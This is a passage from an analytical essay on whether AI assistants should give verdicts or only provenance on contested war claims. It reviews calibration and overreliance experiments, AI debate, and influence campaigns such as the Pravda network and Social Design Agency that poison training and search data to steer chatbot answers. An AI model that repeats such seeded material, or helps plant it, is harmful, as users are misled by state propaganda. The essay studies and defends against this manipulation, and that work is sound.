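The more useful provenance is on its own, the surer an assistant has to be before a verdict is worth the risk. The threshold is 80% if provenance alone is worth nothing, and rises to 86% if it is worth 0.3.

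For any cost *L* of a wrong verdict, the threshold is (*L* + *v*) ÷ (*L* + 1).

| Cost of a wrong verdict | Threshold if provenance is worth 0 | Threshold if provenance is worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 65% |
| 4 | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 90% | 93% |
| 19 | 95% | 96.5% |

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves an equivalent rule but penalizes refusing to answer an answerable question, since the user then has to look elsewhere. The penalty is 2 points, equivalent to *v* = −2. With a 4-point penalty for a wrong answer, the threshold would fall to 40%. The threshold therefore depends heavily on whether a provenance-only answer helps users or just sends them elsewhere.

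*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the confidence threshold for answering in the prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have raised that share further, but it lowered it by less than a percentage point. In an earlier case study that Moon cites, four frontier models did decline more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they would still have scored better by never answering.

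A separate program can apply the threshold instead, using the assistant's confidence after the developer has corrected it against past results. Moon found that this worked better than the prompt at a 50% threshold. But when the correction came from a different set of trivia questions, this method did worse than the prompt at a 75% threshold. News questions change more from week to week than trivia does, so a correction based on last month's claims might not hold for this month's.

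A more capable model also doesn't necessarily make better decisions about when to answer. Lei and colleagues gave 20 models 15,000 questions, half of which the models should have declined, for example because they rested on a false premise. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly but declined only 62% of the others. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62% correctly and declined 92%, and it scored higher than Sol once the scoring took account of how much harm each error would do. Letting models reason for longer made them better at answering but worse at declining.

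### Who sets the costs?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* says that the ideal penalty for an error would reflect real-world harm, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Lei and colleagues had language models compare questions and judge which errors would do the most damage, then checked some of the results against human judgements. For a public assistant, the developer will in practice choose the default penalties, though a business that builds its own product on the model could choose different ones.

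An assistant's mistakes affect its developer and its users differently. A confident error about a war can make the news, but listing sources unnecessarily seldom does. A company that thinks mainly of its reputation will therefore require its assistant to be surer before judging a claim than many users would want.

The threshold also varies between users. A voter who asks on the eve of an election whether a candidate took money from a foreign government has only a few minutes and may not open any of the sources, so provenance alone might be worth only 0.1. If a wrong verdict means a loss of 4, the threshold is 82%. A newsroom deciding whether to publish the same story can gain much more from provenance, because its reporters can call the people involved. It also has more to lose, since it would repeat the error to all its readers and might face a libel claim. With *v* at 0.7 and the loss from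 an error at 9, its threshold is 97%. (All of these values are invented.) If the same newsroom only uses the assistant to sort tips that a reporter will check anyway, a wrong verdict wastes a little time and the threshold can be much lower.

The harm also depends on which mistake the assistant makes. If it tells an editor that fake footage is real, the newsroom may publish it. If it calls real footage fake, as Gemini did with the market fire, the newsroom may miss a story. An editor who considers the first mistake worse needs a higher threshold for calling footage real than for calling it fake.

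### Why contested claims are harder

Calibration can only be measured if somebody eventually finds out what was true. Forecasters decide in advance how they will find out. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) gives every question a rule naming the source that will settle it. A question about British economic growth, for example, is settled by a particular release from the Office for National Statistics. Russia and Ukraine would not agree on such a source for the monastery fire, and the origin of COVID-19 remains unsettled after more than six years. A developer who tests an assistant only on settled claims will be testing it on the easier ones. Models are most overconfident on hard questions, so the assistant's calibration on unsettled claims will probably be worse than the test results suggest.

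The claims people ask about aren't a random sample either. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) covers 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 that asked Grok whether a post on X was true. Among the posts that received a true or false verdict, Grok judged 51.4% to be true. Only 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts are True or Mostly True, because fact-checkers look for claims that seem wrong. An assistant calibrated on a fact-checker's archive will therefore be too quick to call users' claims false.

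The difference can be large. Suppose an assistant finds evidence that is four times as likely to turn up when a claim is false as when it is true. If 11% of claims are true, the probability that this one is false is

(0.89 × 4) ÷ (0.89 × 4 + 0.11) = 97%.

If 51.4% of claims are true, the same evidence gives

(0.486 × 4) ÷ (0.486 × 4 + 0.514) = 79%.

The first figure meets both the 80% and the 86% threshold, and the second meets neither. The 51.4% is Grok's own judgement and may be quite inaccurate, although Perplexity agreed with 84% of a sample of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. That percentage also covers posts on every subject, and the share could be quite different for posts about a missile strike an hour after it happens.

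Truth, origin and intent also each need a separate confidence level, because the assistant can be surer of one than of another. In the earlier example, it was 97% sure that the Patriot story was false but only 78% sure that it was disinformation. With a threshold of 80% or 86%, it should call the story false but not call it disinformation. The threshold for "disinformation" should arguably be higher still, since a mistake would wrongly accuse somebody of lying. On origin, the assistant could be almost certain that Russia's Defence Ministry made the claim but not that the ministry made it first.

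The fact-checking studies by Xu, Yang and Wang and colleagues score only confidence about whether a claim is true. That is what most users want to know. In Wack and Warren's data, about 90% of answered requests concerned the facts of a post, and about 5% concerned who had said something. But an answer that gives only a claim's origin has to get that origin right, and there is little evidence on whether assistants can tell when they have it wrong.

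### Does a number claim too much?

Many people will object that a figure like "83% likely to be false" looks like a measurement but is closer to a hunch, and there is some evidence for this. In the study by Michael and colleagues, models without special training in reasoning gave rounded figures 91% of the time on the lifespan questions, so an exact-looking 83% would often be more precise than anything the model produced. Such figures are also hard to check. To confirm that an assistant's "80%" means 80%, give or take 6 points, a developer would need about 170 settled claims that had all received that number. Few developers will have that many about, say, air strikes, and even 170 is barely enough to tell a threshold of 80% from one of 86%.

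Leaving out a confidence number doesn't remove the uncertainty. A flat "false" could mean the assistant is 99% sure or 81% sure, and the user can't tell which. Confident wording has the same problem. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that when GPT-4o used strongly confident language, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. A provenance-only answer also hides uncertainty, because the user can't tell how sure the assistant is that it has found the right origin or the most important evidence. Numbers at least allow people to detect overconfidence. If an assistant gives 500 verdicts at 90% confidence and only 350 hold up, anyone with the records can show that it is overconfident, which they couldn't do if the verdicts had no stated confidence.

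The reply supports recording an exact number more than it supports displaying one. An assistant can compare the exact figure with its threshold in the background and show the user a range, such as the 80–95% that US intelligence analysts call "very likely". Even a range must be based on a record of similar claims. In the first hours after an attack there may be no such record, and an assistant would do better to say so and name the evidence that would settle the question, such as photographs of the wreckage.

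## Do people rely too much on a verdict?

An assistant will give some wrong verdicts however carefully its developer sets the confidence threshold, and the harm they do depends on how many people believe them. Overreliance means accepting an AI answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting or ignoring one when it is right. It is easy to reduce one by increasing the other, since an assistant that everybody ignored would mislead no one but also help no one. Supporters of showing only the evidence hope that people will use what is good in it and notice what isn't. Researchers have tested versions of this idea several times, mostly on claims unrelated to war or diplomacy.

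### What Google DeepMind's raters did with a verdict

Jain and colleagues ran the most detailed test. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers also built an AI rater that searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim in a sentence and gave a verdict. It matched the fact-checkers on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, who could search the web but had no help from the AI, matched them on 75.1%.

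The AI did much worse when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time. On the other 1,638 sentences, the published totals imply that the AI was right about 92% of the time and the human majority about 82%. This supports giving a verdict when confidence is high. Using the AI's verdict on the high-confidence sentences and the human vote on the other 280 gave 89.3% accuracy overall, higher than either alone.

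The researchers then looked for the best way to help people with the hard sentences. They divided participants into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help. Eight saw different combinations of the AI's search results, evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, and the tenth saw two AI-written arguments for opposite verdicts. The researchers measured underreliance as the share of judgements that people still got wrong when the AI was right, and overreliance as how far accuracy fell below the unaided group's when the AI was wrong.

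| What participants saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is a calculation from the other two figures in its row. (A chart caption in the paper puts the unaided group at 69.3% overall, but only the appendix's 67.3% fits the split between right and wrong.)

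Evidence without a verdict was the only display that helped people when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did best when the AI was right, with underreliance of 14%, but they lost about 16 percentage points when it was wrong, which nearly cancelled out the gain. People who saw only a list of search results did about as well as people with no help, so the benefit seems to come from somebody picking out the relevant quotations.

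The overall advantage of evidence is uncertain, since the gap between 73.3% and 69.8% could be chance. Evidence did beat no help by a statistically significant margin (*p* = 0.023), but the researchers compared nine displays with the unaided group. If no display made any difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one doing this well would be nearly one in five. The harm from wrong verdicts with reasoning is much harder to attribute to chance (*p* < 0.001).

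Adding reasoning or a confidence figure to a verdict caused clear overreliance, while a verdict alone did not. This complicates the case for OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, which favour a verdict with reasons over a one-word ruling, because bad reasons can also be persuasive. I still don't think the one-word ruling is better. People who saw only the verdict may have given it little weight, and a one-word ruling gives users no reasoning to check.

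Warnings didn't stop raters from relying too much on the AI. The researchers told them in several places that its output could be misleading, and labelled each verdict as a prediction that might be wrong. They also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, unaided raters were 67% accurate with the bonus and 61% without it. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict relied on them too much even with the bonus, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

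Practice changed the results more than money did. In a later round, the raters had more experience and got 74.1% of the hard sentences right without help, up from 67.3%. Seeing evidence no longer made a measurable difference to their accuracy, and the full display of evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it to 70.0%. The raters were now clearly better than the AI at these sentences, and its verdicts brought their accuracy back towards its own. An unsure chatbot's verdicts may likewise make a reporter who checks war footage every day less accurate.

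### Do people open the evidence?

Evidence can only help people who look at it. Jain and colleagues put it on the screen and paid people to judge the sentence beside it, but people searching Google rarely open the sources that an AI Overview cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing data and found that only 1% of visits to a page with an Overview led to a click on a cited source. People clicked on a search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. Some of that difference may come from the kinds of question that trigger an Overview, but it remained after the researchers controlled for the main features of the query.

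People open the evidence much more often when it is next to the answer. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking sites. Each claim came with an AI verdict, a certainty figure and two evidence documents that opened with a click on the same page. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people who got links to outside pages clicked at least one only 22–28% of the time.

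Convenience probably explains much of the gap, but the two tasks also differed. In the earlier study, people answered general questions, whereas Warren and colleagues asked their participants to imagine deciding whether to publish a fact-check, which would make most people more careful. In a pilot, participants spent so long on the documents that they paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers had to change the task and add a five-minute limit to make them consider it.

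Participants checked the documents less when the AI explained its verdict. When it gave only its verdict and certainty, 83% opened every document, compared with 55–57% when it added a written explanation. The explanations had no clear effect on how often people accepted wrong advice. Overall, participants accepted wrong advice 35.7% of the time and correct advice 73.4% of the time. This looks better than the DeepMind result, perhaps because these explanations quoted the documents and participants could see when a quotation didn't support the verdict. But every group saw a verdict, so the experiment can't show how people would have done with the evidence alone.

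People who trusted the AI more also reported using the evidence less. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes the same tendency in a study of chatbots used for information search. Some participants with high trust checked nothing, and others checked an answer by asking the same chatbot that had given it. Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm manner. The users who most need a second source are therefore the least likely to open one. To reach them, a provenance-only answer has to quote its evidence instead of just linking to it.

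Participants in the experiment by Warren and colleagues often complained that they couldn't tell where the documents came from. The researchers had removed the names of the sources so that people's opinions of a newspaper or website wouldn't affect the results. Participants still tried to work out the sources from the format and language, and some took statistics as a sign of quality. A document that said a missile had "a 94% probability" of being a Patriot might have impressed them, whoever wrote it. The main thing a provenance-only answer adds to a page of evidence is the name of the source, which this experiment left out.

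### Explanations against search results

Si, Goyal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), had already found the same pattern as the DeepMind study. They asked 80 people to judge the truth of claims that others had written to be hard to check against Wikipedia. Without help, people were right 59% of the time. Those who read ten Wikipedia passages reached 73%, and those who read a ChatGPT explanation that included its verdict reached 74%. People spent one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages.

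When ChatGPT was wrong, reading its explanation left people less accurate than having no help, even though the explanation had looked like the better tool overall. In those cases, people who read the explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people who read the passages and 49% for people with no help. The study used GPT-3.5, which was right about 78% of the claims. Current assistants are wrong less often, but we can't infer from that how people react when they are.

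Si and colleagues also tested whether showing both the verdict and the passages would reduce overreliance. The group that saw both got 87% right when the explanation was correct and 43% when it was wrong. That 43% is below the 54% for passages alone, although with 16 people in each group the difference could be due to chance. Participants who saw both took slightly longer than those with only the passages, so they hadn't simply skipped the reading.

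Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found much the same thing with a newer model. Participants checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. The researchers had deliberately made about 30% of these facts wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an AI explanation. Participants with the paragraphs were faster than those with the article and about as accurate, while those with the explanations missed more of the errors. The test was harsh on explanations because the prompt told the model to justify the answer whether or not it was right. A commercial assistant isn't supposed to do that, but one that has reached a wrong verdict will usually give reasons for it.

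### What "unsure" does to belief

Evidence-only answers and admissions of uncertainty both leave people without a verdict, and one experiment suggests that this can backfire. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 20 true and 20 false political headlines. Some participants also saw an assessment of each headline by ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5 without web search. ChatGPT called 18 of the false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It called three of the true headlines true and four false, and was unsure about the other 13.

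ChatGPT's assessments did not improve people's discernment, measured as the share of true headlines they believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Belief in true headlines fell by 12.75 percentage points when ChatGPT called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9.12 points when it said it was unsure. The first result is ordinary overreliance, but the second is harder to explain because ChatGPT had not called those headlines true.

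These effects rest on very few headlines, four for the first and two for the second, so another set might have given different numbers. The content of ChatGPT's answers may also have contributed. When ChatGPT was unsure, it often said that an event was possible but that it had no information on whether it had happened. That would have somewhat encouraged readers who were inclined to believe the headline, and it gave them no evidence against it. A provenance-only answer about the Patriot missile would at least mention the drone wreckage. The experiment is therefore better evidence against answers that offer no evidence than against well-sourced ones.

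It does expose a problem for an assistant that gives verdicts only some of the time. ChatGPT gave unsure answers on 15 headlines, 13 of which were true, so a reader who took "unsure" as a hint that a headline was probably true would have been right 87% of the time. Similarly, if an assistant calls clear propaganda false and shows only the sources for everything else, its users could soon learn that "no verdict" usually means "not debunked", just as Ukraine's Foreign Ministry took UNESCO's silence about who had attacked the monastery as a position. An assistant that never gave verdicts would not send this signal, but one that sometimes does should say why it is withholding one, for instance because the only evidence so far comes from the two governments.

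Professional-style fact-checks worked much better in the same experiment, raising discernment by 18 points, mainly by making people more willing to believe true headlines. Each one opened with a verdict of true or false, said whether the publisher was trustworthy and added a few supporting details. The comparison with ChatGPT isn't quite fair, because the human fact-checks were always right and the researchers recruited that group about a year later. Still, it shows what people would lose if an assistant withheld correct verdicts. In the later survey experiment on Grok and Perplexity, AI fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional ones had in earlier studies, so the failure in 2023 probably had more to do with a weak model than with general distrust of machines.

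When people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's assessment of a headline, they opened it slightly more than half the time. Those who opened it were more likely to believe false headlines than those who didn't, even when ChatGPT correctly labeled the headlines false. This is probably because people asked about headlines they already believed, and some kept believing them. The same selection problem affects any study that measures a chatbot's effect by comparing its users with everyone else.

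### Two AIs on opposite sides

Another way to withhold a verdict is to have two AIs argue opposite sides and let the user decide. AI safety researchers developed this method, called debate, so that people could supervise systems that know more than they do. They hope a false claim is harder to defend when an equally capable opponent is looking for its weak points. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one side, whether or not that side is right.

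The most relevant test for contested claims is *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). It asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. Participants could question AIs over three rounds. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between AIs, but stayed about the same with a single AI adviser (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

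The single adviser did the most harm when it argued against a correct first answer, after which only 49% of final answers were still correct. It also left people badly overconfident, with a Brier score of 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Debate lowered the score to 0.231. For people with mainstream views, final accuracy was about 15 points higher after a debate than after the single adviser. For sceptics, the difference was under 5 points and could be due to chance. If committed partisans respond as the sceptics did, debate may do least for the people whose beliefs are furthest from the evidence, though the sceptics did become more accurate during the debates.

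*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. After a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again brought no improvement. The gain is large, but accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended not far above it. The published percentages fit a group of 92 people, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the final accuracy may be no better than guessing.

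Debate did not help the raters in the DeepMind study. Those who saw two opposing cases got 64.9% of the hard sentences right, slightly fewer than the 67.3% for people without help. They did not overrely on either case, but they had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it. Carro and colleagues describe mixed results in earlier work. Debate helped when the AIs could read a text that the human judge couldn't, but short debates without full access to the information did not help.

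Debate also has a problem that the accuracy figures don't show. One of the two AIs must argue for something false, and it may have to invent evidence. Si and colleagues tried a simple version in which ChatGPT explained why a claim was true and then why it was false. This cut overreliance, raising accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where a single explanation had been wrong, but accuracy fell from 87% to 73% where the single explanation had been right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. Asked to support it, ChatGPT cited Wikipedia for the third place, although the evidence put Torre fifth. An assistant told to make the best case for the Patriot missile might likewise invent fragments that Russia's Defence Ministry never showed. Limiting each side to quotations from real sources would prevent that, but the debate would then be a provenance-only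 answer.

### How accurate does a verdict have to be?

The experiments can be combined to estimate when a verdict does more good than harm. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. With the DeepMind figures, people who see evidence, reasoning and a verdict will be right in 86*a* + 45(1 − *a*) per cent of cases. People who see only the evidence will be right in 79.3*a* + 64(1 − *a*) per cent. The two are equal when

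6.7*a* = 19(1 − *a*), which means *a* = 74%.

People do better with the evidence alone below 74% and with the verdict above it. The same calculation works for two of the other studies.

| Experiment | Accuracy with one AI's verdict or advice (AI right / AI wrong) | Accuracy with the alternative | Verdict is better if the AI is right more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 86% / 45% | Evidence: 79% / 64% | 74% of the time |
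| Si and colleagues | 87% / 35% | Passages: 79% / 54% | 70% of the time |
| Rahman and colleagues | 84% / 37% | Debate: 70% | 70% of the time |

The studies used different models, claims and people, so the close agreement in the last column is partly luck. The calculation also assumes that people's trust stays the same as an AI improves. If they come to trust a better AI more, its rare mistakes will mislead a larger share of them. The calculation also counts every mistaken belief equally, which is why these figures are lower than the thresholds of 80% and 86% in the earlier example, where a wrong verdict did four times as much harm as a right one did good.

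Even so, the estimate explains why the DeepMind study can seem to support both designs. The AI was right on 60.5% of the hard sentences, well below the threshold, and on about 92% of the others, well above it. When Jain and colleagues later tested all 1,918 sentences, some of the displays with a verdict did better than evidence alone where the AI was more confident. In NPR's test, chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the propaganda stories, which is close to the threshold. But many of the remaining answers were muddled rather than wrong, so the verdicts the chatbots did give were probably right more than three-quarters of the time.

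### From general facts to geopolitics

Most of the participants in these experiments were paid, knew that somebody was testing their judgement and had nothing else to do. A person who asks a chatbot about a missile strike while reading the news will probably spend less time on the evidence than those participants did. That would weaken the provenance-only design more than the verdict design, since a verdict takes a second to read.

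The topics were also mild. A typical sentence in the DeepMind study was about nutrients that feed algae, and the claims in the other studies included the number of Neptune's moons and the energy it takes to build a windmill. The COVID-19 claims and the political headlines are closer to contested geopolitical claims, but they concern American politics or medical research, and none of these experiments concentrated on wars or foreign governments. A Russian or a Ukrainian reading about the monastery has a strong reason to want a particular answer, which few participants had when reading about algae.

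It isn't clear which design such motives would undermine more. People who are shown evidence can keep what suits them and discount the rest. DeVerna and colleagues found a hint of this. When ChatGPT was unsure about a true headline, participants were less likely to believe it if it clashed with their party's interests. But people can also dismiss a verdict by deciding that the assistant is biased, and then they may not read the evidence under it. To compare the two designs, an experiment would need participants from both sides of a conflict.

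The last difference is in the evidence. Jain and colleagues sorted their results by whether the AI's final verdict was right. They note that its search results and quotations could still be sound when the verdict was wrong, which may be why seeing only those did people no harm. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten passages sometimes lacked a fact that people needed to judge the claim. When they did, accuracy was lower with every kind of help, and much lower for people who had the passages. An assistant assessing a geopolitical claim can have worse evidence, with sources missing on one side and false on the other. Leaving out the verdict does not correct a false source, such as the video that Meta AI attributed to *Le Point*.

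## How can each design be manipulated?

The people who made the fake *Le Point* video wanted viewers to mistake it for the magazine's own reporting, and Meta AI made that mistake. They may not have been targeting chatbots, but other propagandists are. They can try to change the verdict of an assistant that judges claims, or get their material included among the sources shown by one that only reports where claims come from.

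### How false material gets into an answer

The slowest way to manipulate an assistant is through its training data. A language model learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, and tends to absorb whatever that text repeats. In some languages, governments produce a good deal of that text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collected 118 million articles from state media, found that such outlets supply up to 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. When an assistant answers from training, it has no source page to show. If it then searches for one to cite, it may find a page unrelated to how it learned the claim, so showing provenance doesn't expose this kind of contamination.

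Corrections can enter a model in the same way. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four leading models on 63 fabricated stories from eight influence operations and collected 2,268 answers. The models rejected 93% of the stories that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, but only 76% of the others. They also tended to use the vocabulary of the published corrections, which suggests that they had learned from them. Newspaper coverage may explain part of the gap, since fact-checkers prefer prominent stories, which newspapers also cover. The models repeated the disinformation in only 3% of answers, but another 16% would have left a user unable to tell whether the story was true.

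Manipulation through web search is much faster. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, somebody posted a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. Researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that makes fake whistleblower videos. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview were repeating the accusation by the next morning. The Overview cited pages that didn't mention the accusation. No company retrains its models overnight, so the assistants must have picked it up through search.

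The user's question can also bring in false material, because it shapes what the assistant searches for. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) put questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages. The chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of their answers to neutral questions, 18% of their answers to loaded ones, and 24% when the user claimed to be a journalist and asked for material to support a fixed opinion. Each percentage rests on only five questions and their translations. Some of the increase also comes from the chatbots following instructions, since a person who asks for a list of Ukrainian war crimes will get the outlets that publish such lists.

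### The Pravda network and the Social Design Agency

The best-known attempt to fill the web with such material is the Pravda network, a group of websites named after the Russian word for "truth". VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign online interference, exposed it in February 2024. The network has more than 190 sites, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model whose developers removed the network from its training data. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, almost 10,000 a day, according to an American Sunlight Project count reported in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, explains that the sites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing their own articles.

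The German broadcaster DW cites a NewsGuard estimate that some Pravda pages get around 1,000 visitors a month, while RT's website gets more than 14.4 million visits. This low readership is the main reason to think that the network's articles are written for machines. Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, also quotes John Mark Dougan, a pro-Kremlin propagandist, who told a Moscow meeting in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But a network with few readers could also belong to a contractor paid by the article, and Dougan's remark shows only that people were discussing the idea.

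A leak in 2026 provided better evidence of intent. The Social Design Agency (SDA) is a Moscow company that the US, the UK and the EU have sanctioned for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. Baker and Bengani (2026) reviewed 73 files dated May 2023 to April 2026 for the Bloomberg investigation *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*. The files contain plans for imitation encyclopedias, news outlets and think tanks to influence what people and chatbots read about politics. According to a document on Germany, 200,000 web pages already existed, and the target was "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. A proposal for Armenia, written less than two months before its June election, described a copy of Wikipedia that would include invented crimes by a leading politician.

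Bloomberg confirmed part of this. Internet records showed that 42 websites in the leaked screenshots existed. The reporters also found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia, which their provider suspended two days after the election, and a supposed think tank that rewrote other people's research. One of its articles summarised a paper presented at a French institute and concluded that Europe faced a political and economic crisis, a claim that wasn't in the paper. The figure of 200,000 pages comes from the agency, which was trying to impress a client. Baker and Bengani don't report any chatbot repeating the material. A lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, doubted that a copy could last without many editors to keep it up to date.

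### Grooming or data voids?

Researchers disagree about why chatbots sometimes repeat this material. One explanation is LLM grooming, which means publishing large amounts of propaganda online so that language models learn or retrieve it. Another is data voids, which are topics with so few reliable sources that unreliable ones dominate search results.

The case for grooming rests largely on a NewsGuard test from March 2025, in which ten chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims as fact a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) object in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, used obscure ones designed to evade safeguards, and mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, four times each from Britain and four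 times each from Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the disinformation, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

Those 34 citations came in reply to very specific questions that closely matched Pravda stories, such as ones about biological laboratories in Armenia. Questions about famous falsehoods that reputable outlets had already debunked produced none. If grooming had worked in general, Pravda sites should have turned up for both kinds of question. The test is limited, since it used only 13 prompts and almost all the citations came from Copilot.

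I think the two explanations are mostly compatible, because grooming explains why a page exists and a data void explains why a chatbot picks it. In January 2025, Russian state media invented a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen and reported that a Russian strike had killed him in Ukraine. Almost nothing else online mentioned that name, and several chatbots repeated the story. Anyone who invents an event also creates a data void, since honest reporters have nothing to write about until somebody notices the lie. According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack found that AI tools were inaccurate more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were sparse. Propagandists can produce plenty of questionable sources themselves, but they usually have to find a topic with few reliable ones or invent a story that nobody else has covered.

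The results of a much larger test fit neither explanation well. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about the 2026 Latvian election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for 1% of the citations of these sources, and most of the rest went to Russian state media and institutions that operate openly. The citations were most common on well-documented topics, where there should be no void to exploit, and their number didn't rise before the election. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly attribute the citations to how assistants choose sources in each language.

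FDD (2026) found state-aligned media in 57% of the chatbot answers it examined, and similarly attributes this to the outlets' large output, global reach and ease of access. Its count is broad, including Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency, and every prompt told the chatbot to cite its sources. If FDD's explanation is right, a developer who blocks only the covert networks will remove very little of the state material in an assistant's answers. But most of that material comes from outlets that an assistant could easily label.

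### Flipping a verdict, or getting onto the list

Poisoned sources can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates news sites for disinformation risk, tested this in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), using topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that GDI says Russia had not captured. Mistral said yes and named Russia's Defence Ministry as its source. Claude said that the ministry had announced the capture, that every report it found came from Russian state media quoting the ministry, and that it could find no independent confirmation. Claude's answer was much better than Mistral's, and it was close to a provenance-only answer.

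Over all such topics, each model repeated the contested or false claim in about 70% of 128 answers, but GDI also counted answers that repeated a claim in order to question it. Mistral stated the claim as true in about a third of all its answers, and Claude did so in about a fifth. Mistral's answers also varied when it was asked about Volnoye eight times, from saying there was no evidence of a capture to presenting the capture as fact. Someone who wants a chatbot to confirm a story can therefore ask again. Sadeghi reports that Russian and Chinese state media have already quoted chatbots' answers in support of unsubstantiated claims. A flat "yes" is more useful to someone seeking such a quote than a paragraph of attributions.

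But it is easier to get onto a list of sources than to change a verdict. In Alyukov and colleagues' test, only four of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used it to support a false claim. All 34 still showed the link, and among the 30 that didn't support the claim, only one explicitly called the site a source of disinformation. About ten presented Pravda as one voice among "conflicting reports". A verdict design would have resisted the propaganda in most of these cases, but a provenance-only design would have let the network appear next to real news organisations as one side of an argument, which was its aim.

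Unreliable sources do the most damage when the list contains few reliable ones. In an interview for the Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth*, the researcher Kylan Rutherford describes an earlier study from the same laboratory. The study found that Google helped people judge misinformation when it returned reliable links, but could increase their belief in the misinformation when good sources were scarce.

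Accusations are a particular problem for provenance, because an assistant that reports only who said what can spread a smear without making an error. Microsoft's and Google's chatbots failed when somebody asked whether Talarico *had been accused* of abuse. The literal answer was yes, because he was accused in the fake video. If the victim responds, the assistant would list an allegation and a denial, as it would for a real scandal. According to Baker and Bengani, a message in a leaked SDA chat said that a false story about a villa in France had become so popular that Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had to deny it.

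### Ten sources or one?

Copies cause trouble for both designs because they look like corroboration. Suppose a claim starts with a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that each source doubles the odds, because it is twice as likely to report the claim if it is true as if it is false. If ten sources looked into the matter independently, the odds become

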